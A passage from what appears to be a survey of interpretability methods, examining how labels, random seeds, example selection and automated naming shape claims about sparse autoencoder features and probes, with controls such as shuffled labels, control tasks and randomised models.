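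Suppose that a dictionary has 16,384 features, none of which has anything to do with the concept, and that each classifies 200 balanced items by guessing independently. By the calculation used earlier for layers, accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.54 points, and the best of 16,384 draws lies on average 3.97 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score of the best feature is

50 + 3.97 × 3.54 ≈ 64 percent.

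Choosing a feature from the dictionary conveys up to 14 bits, compared with five bits for choosing one of 32 layers. With 1,000 items, the best feature would reach about 56 percent.

Real features are active on few inputs, which limits this kind of inflation but creates another. A feature that is active on only ten of the 200 items can't get above 55 percent accuracy, because its value is the same on the other 190. But it can look perfectly specific to someone who checks which items activate it, since all ten may be positive by chance. If the ten items are random, the chance of this is about 1 in 1,300, so a dictionary with 16,384 such features would contain about 13 that are active only on positive examples.

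Testing on labels that weren't used to choose the features reveals both errors. SAEBench chooses features on 4,000 examples and scores them on 1,000 others, so its probing results aren't inflated by reusing the same examples.

If labels were used to pick a feature, testing it on new labelled examples doesn't make the choice unsupervised. A large dictionary has features for many real properties, and might include separate ones for insults, swearing and angry punctuation, each of which distinguishes toxic comments from polite ones to some degree. Which feature ranks first depends on the comments collected, so the result shows that the feature predicts toxicity on such comments, but not that training produced a feature specifically for toxicity.

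### Testing the chosen features by intervention

Researchers often choose a feature to change the model's behaviour. They may steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, or ablate the feature by setting it to zero. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether features chosen by association have the effects the association suggests.

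They proved that, in general, association can't determine the effect. Their simplest example has two numbers that are equal on every natural prompt, while the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output. No amount of labelled natural text would reveal this, because the two numbers never differ there.

For the experiments, they used SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and eleven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and arithmetic. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. The output of interest was the probability that the model gave to the expected answer. For each feature they compared two predictions:

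- the change implied by a linear probe, which is fitted to how the feature and the output vary together across prompts;
- the change implied by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activations.

For features chosen by an association-based importance test, the typical steering effect estimated from the gradient was only 3 to 5 percent as large as the probe implied. The measured effects of small steering steps closely matched the gradient estimates. When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases with any effect, compared with 17 to 35 percent for the probe.

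The second range looks worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as an error, so it doesn't show that the probe usually predicts the wrong direction. Part of the gap also arises because the probe was applied only to the last token. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, around a third of the selected features had an appreciable effect where the probe implied almost none, mostly because they were never active at that token.

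The ranking of the features can also be misleading. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked first for the task barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. Sets of features chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe coefficient for every model and task, which is better evidence of the problem.

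These results matter for the claim that a feature is the model's own representation of a concept, since that claim requires the feature to affect behaviour. But the method still needs labels, because someone has to specify "Turkish" as the answer of interest to compute the gradient. The method finds features that influence a chosen answer, and a feature can do that without representing the language or the country.

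### How much of a dictionary depends on chance

An SAE starts from random weights, so training it again gives a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the difference by training two SAEs with 32,768 entries on the same activations from Pythia 160M, in the same order, with different seeds. They then paired each entry in one with an entry in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by input weights and matching by direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

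By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42 percent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with the older ReLU design were more stable than TopK SAEs. Even across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

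Many of the unshared features are hard to interpret, but some are clear. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest match in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher interested in legal citations could have found or missed the first feature depending on the seed.

The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. For one ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million activations gave a reconstruction score of 0.993, against 0.995 for the reference. The features converged much more slowly than the score. The table shows the share of features that met the same standard as in the seed experiment.

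| Training activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

A good reconstruction score is therefore no evidence that another run would produce the same features. The figures may even overstate the overlap between runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. With thousands of entries, this would be an unlikely coincidence unless both runs started from the same random weights. If they did, changing the seed as well would probably lower the overlap.

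Ghosh and colleagues also varied which activations they kept. Choosing activations that were as far apart as possible, instead of a random sample, improved automated interpretability in 79 percent of comparisons but made reconstruction worse, so the better sample again depends on what the features are for.

Dictionary size changes the features more systematically. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these features added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the directions in a large dictionary. Many of these directions split into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary, so the large dictionary's features were not basic units. They suggest choosing the size that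 suits the task, which is practical but makes the task part of the method.

The information in SAE features may be reproducible even when its division into dictionary entries isn't. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and that groups of them span much the same space from one seed to the next. The claim that a model's activations contain information about legal citations can therefore hold across seeds, but a single dictionary isn't enough evidence that "legal citation" is one of the model's own units.

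### Proposing concepts and testing them

If an SAE's features match known concepts well, they should make good probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary probes on the activations. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE classifiers did worse than plain logistic regression when labels were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. A good dictionary should help in these conditions, because it would narrow the search to a few meaningful features.

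The comparison is fair because both methods use labels and differ mainly in whether they use the dictionary. It suggests that anyone who already has a concept and labelled examples should start with logistic regression. SAE features still have some use as detectors, since in SAEBench, classifiers on a few SAE features clearly outperformed classifiers on the same number of the model's raw coordinates.

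In *Position* (2025), Peng and colleagues reply that such tests miss what SAEs are good for. They argue that SAEs do badly when the researcher wants to detect or act on a known concept, but do well at finding unknown concepts, which logistic regression can't do because it needs labels. For example, an auditor may want to know which unsuspected properties of a text bias a model's output, or a medical researcher may look for unknown factors that predict a patient's health.

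This is a good defence of the training objective, which favours no concept in advance, but it doesn't make the whole procedure unsupervised. The medical researcher still has to rank thousands of features by how well they predict an outcome, and the outcome is a label. Testing on fresh patients would correct any overestimate of how well the top features predict it, and the concept could still be new, but the researcher would still have picked it because it predicts an outcome they chose.

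Dependence on the seed is a smaller problem when features are used to suggest hypotheses. If a feature suggests that a model treats legal citations in a special way and new examples confirm it, the finding stands even if another dictionary would not have suggested it. Seed dependence matters more when a search finds nothing. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that a complete list of a model's features could show that it will never lie. But when two runs on the same activations share fewer than half of their features, the absence of a feature for lying from one dictionary is very weak evidence about the model.

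## Naming features

Researchers have to name an SAE feature before they can report that it stands for something, such as legal citations. An SAE can have 16,384 features, too many for most people to name by hand, so researchers usually have a language model name them. They don't tell the model which concept to find, but the examples they show it, the instructions they write and the words it tends to use limit the names it can give.

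### From activating texts to a scored name

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced automated naming in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 described individual neurons of the older GPT-2. Researchers now apply much the same steps to SAE features:

1. They run a collection of texts through the model and record how strongly each token activates the feature.
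2. They pick a few texts, usually those with the highest activations, and mark the tokens responsible.
3. They ask a language model, the namer, what the texts have in common.
4. They give the name to another language model, the scorer, which uses it to predict where the feature will be active in other texts.
5. They compare the predictions with the real activations and keep the names that score above a cut-off.

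Bills and colleagues had the scorer predict an activation for every token. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guesses. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used yes-or-no questions, which take less compute. For the detection score, the scorer decides which texts activate the feature. For the fuzzing score, it decides whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate the feature. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

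Expectations can enter at each step.

| Choice | How it can affect the name |
|---|---|
| Texts sampled | Encyclopedia articles contain little evidence about a feature for program code |
| Examples shown | The strongest activations suggest narrow names, and a spread of strengths suggests broad ones |
| Prompt | A request for one common pattern gets one, even if the feature has two |
| Namer's vocabulary | A pattern with no ordinary word for it gets the nearest word |
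| Score | If the non-activating texts are easy to rule out, names that are too broad still pass |
| Cut-off | It determines how many features count as interpretable |

The prompts in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) are typical. They asked the namer for the common pattern across all the examples in one or two sentences, and gave "Mathematical equations and formulas" as a model answer. The namer could answer that the pattern was unclear, but nothing in the prompt suggested that there might be two patterns. Each text was 32 tokens long, so a feature that depends on the topic of a whole document would have been hard to recognise.

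### A good score for a poor name

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of 100,000 texts, and its ten strongest activations are all on citations of Supreme Court cases. The namer labels the feature "Supreme Court citations". The collection contains 160 such citations, and the feature is active on 150 of them. The name's precision, the share of matching texts on which the feature is active, is 150/160, or 94 percent. Its recall, the share of the feature's activations that the name covers, is 150/1,000, or 15 percent, which leaves the other 850 activations unexplained.

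A detection test that compares a feature's ten strongest activations with ten random non-activating texts will not reveal that a label fits only a small share of the texts that activate the feature. The scorer accepts all of the first group and almost certainly none of the second, for a perfect score of 1. If the activating texts were a random sample of all 1,000, the scorer would recognise only 15 percent of them. It could not distinguish the rest from the non-activating texts, so the score would be 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.58.

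The opposite mistake is harder to catch. Suppose another feature is active only on the 160 citations, and the namer calls it "legal text", which describes 2,000 texts in the collection.

| Name | Precision | Recall | Detection, strongest activations | Detection, random activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Supreme Court citations" | 94% | 15% | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| "Legal text" | 8% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

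The second name also fits 1,840 legal texts that don't activate the feature, but these make up less than 2 percent of the non-activating texts, so a random sample of ten will usually contain none of them. To expose the error, someone has to think of including other legal texts for comparison.

One could defend the first name by arguing that strong activations matter more because they contribute more to the reconstruction. But if the citations activate the feature at a strength of 10 and the other texts at a strength of 2, the citations account for 1,500 of a total activation of 3,200, so the name still leaves out more than half of the feature's activity.

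### One direction, several concepts

The choice of texts can completely change the name a feature gets. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before automated naming existed. They compared the sentences from several datasets that most strongly activated individual neurons and other directions in BERT, an early language model. For the same direction, the top sentences from one dataset often suggested a single, simple concept, while those from another suggested a different one. The researchers attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

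A direction that mixes two properties can appear to represent a different one in each dataset. Suppose a text scores 3 points for being about sport and 4 for being a question. In a dataset of only questions, every text gets the 4 points, so the texts about sport score highest. In a dataset of sports reports, every text gets the 3 points, so the questions score highest. The labels "sport" and "questions" would each pass a test on new texts from the dataset they came from but fail on the other dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing such interpretations on more than one dataset.

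### How much the score depends on the pipeline

Van der Ben and colleagues measured the effect of four choices on naming scores, using SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. They aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment and varied one choice at a time:

- the collection of texts (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or program code from GitHub);
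- the draw of examples, with five random draws of ten texts from the 100 strongest activations;
- the namer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini);
- the wording of the name, with three paraphrases of each.

For comparison, they also scored three SAE designs with everything else fixed. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used a purity score, which is high if the strongest activations fall on texts that clearly express the named concept. The table gives the percentage of variance due to each choice, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

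| Score | Texts | Draw | Namer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The four pipeline choices together outweigh the SAE design in every row, so a small difference in naming scores between two papers is little evidence that one has the better dictionary. The percentages in each row add up to about 100, so they leave out differences between individual features. Van der Ben and colleagues measure those differences with a reliability coefficient, the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score and near 0 if scores change too much to reveal anything lasting about a feature.

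The simulation score had a reliability of 0.86 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus when only the wording of the names changed, but its reliability fell to about zero for both when the draw changed. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would. One feature received almost identical names in five draws and had a detection score of 0.65 every time, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

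The draw results may overstate the problem. For Pythia, the average simulation score over all the features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Chance differences from picking each feature's examples separately would mostly cancel out over about 240 features, leaving the averages only a few hundredths apart. Something must have changed for all the features at once, perhaps the texts on which the scorer made its predictions. A pipeline without this instability might depend much less on the draw. Differences between the texts could also explain the low reliability across collections, since a feature for program code should score differently on Wikipedia. But the ten best features changed even between the Pile and C4, which are both broad collections of web text.

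When scores are unstable, a researcher's expectations can influence which name is chosen. A researcher who tries several draws or namers and keeps the name that makes the most sense has used a label to choose it, even if a language model wrote every candidate.

### What people find when they check the names

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool that helps people find out why a feature's name fails. They applied it to an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma-2-9B. Each feature came with 20 texts that activated it, drawn from across the range of activation strengths, along with names from three language models and three scores for each name. Three experts spent about two hours each sorting features into five categories. They assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest.

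| Category | What the expert sees | Features (first / second / third expert) |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The names fit the activating texts | 8,403 / 7,567 / 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The activating texts share no clear pattern | 7,123 / 7,369 / 7,613 |
| Missed context | The names omit a shared topic or tone | 731 / 243 / 590 |
| Missed syntax | The names omit a shared spelling or part of a word | 70 / 1,187 / 820 |
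| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 / 18 / 42 |

By these counts, a better namer would not help with most of the failures, because the texts have no visible pattern to name. In one case of incoherent splitting, a feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both names were accurate, so the problem was noticeable only to someone who compared the two.

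The counts are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the categories with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them labelled with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in every category, the experts' decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The experts also disagreed widely on the two categories of missed patterns. They agreed that noisy activations are the most common failure, and that finding is more trustworthy than any single number in the table.

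A rule that used only scores and cut-offs identified 10 percent of the noisy features as noisy and passed 58 percent as well explained. In their sessions, the experts identified between 67 and 87 percent. This shows that a cut-off can approve names for features without a clear pattern, but the rule used here was lenient. It accepted average scores above 0.35, although guessing gives 0.5, so a stricter cut-off might have caught more of the noisy features.

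The namer's suggestions can also bias human checks. One expert read the suggested names before the activating texts. This expert found few matches for the name "missing" for one feature and rejected it, but accepted it on a second look after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The same expert reversed two other decisions in this way. The other two experts formed their own idea from the texts first and did not have this problem. Agreement between the three namers is only limited reassurance, because language models may share biases, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

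### What a feature does after it becomes active

A name based on activating texts describes when a feature is active, which can differ from what the feature does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, study what features do by using the weights of the model and the SAE, without any texts. A language model multiplies its final activation by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Multiplying a feature's direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the feature makes more likely.

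A feature counted as semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged across layers, 24 percent of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26 percent in Gemma-2-9B met these criteria. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50 percent in the last.

These shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting features by hand, and on what they count as a concept. The spelling test favours groups like "freezer", "freezing" and "frozen". A feature can fail it and still have a meaning. For example, one that promotes "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks" would probably fail, although a person would see the connection at once.

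Some features also influence attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. At each token, an attention head computes a query and compares it with keys from that token and earlier ones to determine where to take information from. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's direction by the next layer's query and key matrices. They found some features that would focus a head's attention on a few others, and some that would attract attention from many.

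To check these predictions, they set single features to zero in texts that strongly activated them, and separately zeroed comparison features of equal strength at the same token. Zeroing the features predicted to focus attention changed it by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as zeroing the comparison features, depending on the model and layer. For the features predicted to attract attention, the ratio was 9 to 37. The tests used the text that activated each feature most strongly, so the typical effect may be smaller. But they show that a feature can have a function that no description of its activating texts mentions. Some of the features that experts would call noisy could have such a function, though neither study tested this.

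### When a judge supplies the name and the sign

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, use a language model to supply both the name and the sign of each PCA component. Their method looks for differences in writing style as follows:

1. It generates 30 answers to one prompt, such as a request for a message celebrating a project launch.
2. It averages the activations over each answer and runs PCA on the 30 averages.
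3. For each of the first two components, it generates one text while adding the direction to the activations and another while subtracting it.
4. A judge, Llama 3 8B Instruct, compares the two texts and names the difference.
5. The same judge decides which text has more of the named quality, and this sets the sign.

Mallavarapu and Gu describe the method as having "no supervision at any stage". The PCA is unsupervised and no person labels the answers, but they instruct the judge to name the most prominent stylistic difference in exactly one word, without naming the subject matter. The judge must therefore answer with a word for style even if a component mainly reflects length or topic. By writing this prompt, the researchers decided that the components would be about style, and the judge chose the particular style from its own vocabulary.

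As a test of the names, eight annotators listed the style controls they would like for each of 20 prompts. A name counted as correct if a sentence-comparison model rated its similarity to a requested control at 0.65 or more. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8 percent of the names passed. The share depends on the cut-off. In one run, it fell from 80 percent at 0.40 to 62.5 percent at 0.65 and 25 percent for exact matches.

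This test measures whether people want to control the things named, not whether the names describe the components. The annotators made about 31 requests per prompt, so a judge that always answered "formality" might pass often. Shuffling the names between prompts would show how often. Mallavarapu and Gu did run another comparison, which suggests that the activations contribute something. When they applied PCA to a separate model's representations of the finished texts, only 38.4 percent of the names passed, and many components reflected length or shared vocabulary.

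In another test, raters judged that the texts from the two ends fit the name well in 75.6 percent of ratings. This is better evidence about the names, although the raters, like the judge, saw generated extremes rather than ordinary answers. The names were also fairly stable, with 82.5 percent reappearing when the method started from new random answers. That figure is based on matching names, not directions, so two quite different directions would count as a match if the judge called both "formality".

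*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) turned the method into a writing tool with a slider for each component. The judge now reads sampled answers from the two ends and returns the name and the sign in one reply. For the project-launch message, the sliders were "Formality", "Enthusiasm" and "Tone". What the sign means depends closely on the name. A text can be more or less formal, but it is unclear what more tone would mean, so it is also unclear what the judge's choice of a positive end means for that slider.

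The paper describes the sliders as "interface hypotheses" that users should inspect and correct, a much weaker claim than discovery. The 16 people who tried the tool mostly agreed that the names described what the sliders did (median 5 on a seven-point scale). They were less sure that the sliders changed only what the names described (median 4.5, not reliably above the neutral 4).

In a small follow-up, eight other people judged the sliders' names alongside names that a chatbot had proposed from the prompt alone. They considered 81 percent of the PCA names and 84 percent of the chatbot's names useful, so a name's usefulness is little evidence that it came from the activations. The PCA names were more often useful ones that people had not anticipated, by 29 to 17 percent, so the activations may add some variety.

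### Treating a name as a hypothesis

The best reply to these concerns is that a name is a hypothesis, and its origin doesn't matter if it passes a fair test. Someone may get the name "legal citations" from ten unrepresentative texts, but anyone can then write new texts with and without legal citations and check whether the feature responds as predicted. They can also strengthen the feature and see how the output changes.

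Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) automate such tests in *From Input to Output*. A language model names what activates a feature, then writes texts that should activate it and closely related texts that should not. At least 80 percent of each group must behave as predicted. Using related texts addresses the weakness of random comparisons. The first group can expose a name that is too broad. For example, a feature for Supreme Court citations named "legal text" would stay inactive on most of the legal texts in that group. The method also names what the feature promotes. It strengthens the feature, records which next tokens become more or less likely, and checks how well the name separates them.

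On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, the names for activating texts scored 91 percent, compared with 78 percent for an earlier automated method. The final scores are probably somewhat inflated because the system revises names for up to ten rounds using feedback from the tests, may rewrite the test texts, and keeps the best round. Scoring the final names once on fresh texts would correct this.

Testing a feature's names on new texts would not settle which one is right. Of 250 features, 215 had one name that passed for the feature's input and one that passed for its output, and for 70.7 percent of these the two names had different meanings. One feature was active on text about tourism and promoted particular destinations, such as Malibu and Puglia. Another was active on "progress" and related words but promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", with no apparent connection. "Progress"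 and "British English" are both tested names for that feature, and a paper that reported only one would mislead readers about it.

Liu and colleagues improve on this by adding a third description that connects the two ends, but several names can fit even one end. A feature that responds to texts about tourism might represent tourism, leisure travel or words beginning with "tour". If two of these names lead to the same prediction for 95 percent of texts, a test on 20 random texts has a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of including none on which their predictions differ. Texts that a language model writes to illustrate "tourism" may be even less informative, since most will be typical examples that fit all three names.

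A name that passes a test predicts the feature's activations, or its effects, on the kind of text used in that test. Choosing between rival names requires texts for which they lead to different predictions. If the names are "the word 'tour'" and "tourism", for example, such texts include a description of a beach holiday that never uses the word "tour", or a soldier's account of a tour of duty. Someone has to think of the rival name before writing those texts, and the namer can't propose a name for a concept it has no words for.

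## Measuring how much the labels contributed

Researchers may have used labels to choose the examples, the layer, the sign and the feature itself before they name a direction or feature. Several checks can measure how much the result depends on those choices. It makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work, because the others build on it.

### A record of every choice

A researcher can begin by listing every choice, the options for it and what decided it. Suppose that someone runs CCS on 400 yes-or-no questions with a 32-layer model and reports an accuracy of 82 percent. (This study and all its numbers are invented.)

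| Choice | Options | What decided it | Answers used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | One public dataset | Half must have the answer "Yes" | Yes |
| Prompt | 1 | An earlier paper did well with it | Indirectly |
| Starting point | 10 per layer | Lowest CCS loss | No |
| Layer | 32 | Highest accuracy on the 400 questions | Yes |
| Sign | 2 | Highest accuracy on the 400 questions | Yes |

The list should include options the researcher tried and dropped, and it is more reliable if kept during the work. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, logged every departure from the original plan, with its date and whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result.

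A record shows uses of labels that can't be detected from the score, such as balancing the questions. It doesn't show how much each use mattered, and it omits anything the researcher forgot or never thought of as a choice. For example, the prompt in the table is easy to leave out because there was only one.

### Random directions and shuffled labels

To measure what the search achieves without any fitting, the researcher repeats it with random directions in place of the fitted ones. At each layer they draw ten random directions, keep the one with the lowest CCS loss and give it whichever sign scores better. Then they report the best layer, as in the real study. A single repeat could score well by chance, so they do this 200 times. Suppose the average score is 71 percent.

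The 82 percent should therefore be compared with 71 percent rather than with the 50 percent expected by chance. Of the 32 points above chance, 21 required no fitting. Those 21 points come partly from the labels used to choose the layer and the sign, and partly from contrast pairs in which truth accounts for much of the difference. Such pairs also explain why Roger's random probes did well on easy datasets.

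Shuffling the answers gives a different baseline. The researcher keeps the CCS directions, assigns the 400 answers to the questions at random and chooses the layer and sign again. If this gives 54 percent on average, the search adds about 4 points even when the answers have nothing to do with the activations. Russo and Zou's upper bound on this gain is about 7 points for 64 options and 400 questions. The shuffle has to come before the first step that uses labels. Someone who chooses the layer and sign with the real answers and shuffles them only for the final score will get about 50 percent, however much the labels contributed earlier.

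*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge in language models, shuffled the targets, retrained the probe ten times and averaged the results. For regression tasks, it used the share of the control's error that the real probe removes:

error reduction = 1 − (real error / control error).

With random directions as the control, fitting reduced errors by 38 percent in the invented study (1 − 18/29 = 0.38). The spread of the random results matters too. If 3 of the 200 random searches reached 82 percent or more, the chance of getting such a score without fitting would be about 2 percent, or (3 + 1)/(200 + 1).

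The 11-point gap measures what fitting adds when labels choose the layer and sign. To measure what the labels add, the researcher has to replace those choices with rules that use no labels, such as taking the layer with the lowest loss and the sign that agrees with the model's own answers. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Answers choose the layer and sign | Rules without answers choose them |
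|---|---|---|
| CCS | 82% | 74% |
| Random directions | 71% | 58% |

The labels add 8 points to CCS and 13 to random directions, because a favourable choice improves a poor direction more. Fitting adds 16 points without labels but only 11 with them, so the gap in the left column understates how much CCS improves accuracy. For questions that nobody can answer, the relevant figure is the 74 percent, because no labels are available.

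These numbers don't show that the direction represents truth. A direction for some other property that usually coincides with truth would also beat random directions. So would a probe that had found one of Farquhar and colleagues' planted distractors, if someone scored it against the distractor. Every version of the search also used the same questions, pairs and prompt, so the comparison doesn't measure what the labels contributed to those.

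### Control tasks

Plain shuffling destroys every regularity in the labels, including ones that a probe could exploit without reading the intended property. A control task keeps one such regularity and randomises the rest. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which studied parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept it fixed across sentences, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only memorise a tag for each word.

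They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | first | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | first | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | first | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

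The large network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags. Because it can memorise almost any tags, its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Selectivity also reverses the accuracy ranking of the layers, placing the second above the first.

Researchers have since disputed what selectivity measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 percent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that random labels cannot be encoded in the activations. A control tag depends only on the identity of its word, which activations usually encode. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe memorises well or that the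 activations make words easy to identify. Hewitt and Liang suggest the second explanation for ELMo's first layer.

High selectivity is evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't rule out that a probe is responding to a correlated property. Barez and colleagues take it to mean that the activations encode the property itself, yet Klein's probes for restaurant service could have been highly selective while still responding to opinions about the food. To rule out a suspected shortcut, researchers need a control that tests for that shortcut.

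*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the activations at a position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can identify positions. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average of 0.26 AUROC with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B, so they had learned something besides position.

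CCS and PCA don't use labels during fitting, so they can't memorise random ones. But shuffling labels within groups is useful for testing any step that uses them, such as sorting examples into pairs. In the benchmark programs that Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used, every reference solution was correct and every program by a language model was wrong, so shuffling the labels within each kind of author would change nothing. The shuffled control would score exactly as well as the real procedure, which would have shown before any fitting that the data could not separate correctness from authorship.

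### Randomised models

A result can beat shuffled labels and still have little to do with what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The 2025 paper repeats the exercise with a BERT model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some principal components correlated significantly with sentiment, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

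Correcting for the number of components tested would remove the first result but would not explain the second, which probably arises because even random weights preserve some information about the words in a sentence. To find out what training contributed, a researcher has to run the same analysis on a randomised model and compare the two scores. The paper also suggests using partly trained models and models with only some blocks randomised, which are useful for different questions.

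Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in several versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- models with all their weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance;
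- models randomised in the same way except for the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output;
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of every token.

Heap and colleagues had a language model name 100 features from each SAE, then computed fuzzing scores for the names. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. In the smallest models the randomised versions did worse, so how well the scores distinguish trained from randomised models depends on model size.

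Defenders of SAEs replied in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, that the scores are at fault. An SAE on a random model still learns features that respond to a single token, which are the easiest to name and predict. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic had already trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023. Anthropic found many single-token features but could not make sense of most of the others. The commenter also mentioned a feature for a token's position in the text, which they did not expect an SAE to find in a random model.

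Heap and colleagues' own measurements support much of this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in randomised models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their names well. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs miss what a trained model has learned. In an earlier title they said that SAEs can interpret random transformers, but in the current one they blame the metrics.

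The reply is a stronger defence of SAEs than of claims that rest on a naming score. In a model that kept its trained embeddings but had random weights everywhere else, a feature whose strongest activations all fell on the word "tasks" received a name about jobs and responsibilities in professional settings. Someone using labels to search for a feature about work could have found this one, given it that name and perhaps passed a test on new texts, even though the layers that processed the word were untrained. Also running the search on a randomised model would reveal this problem, but it would not catch a feature that depends on training and represents a different concept from the one in its name.

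### Random dictionaries

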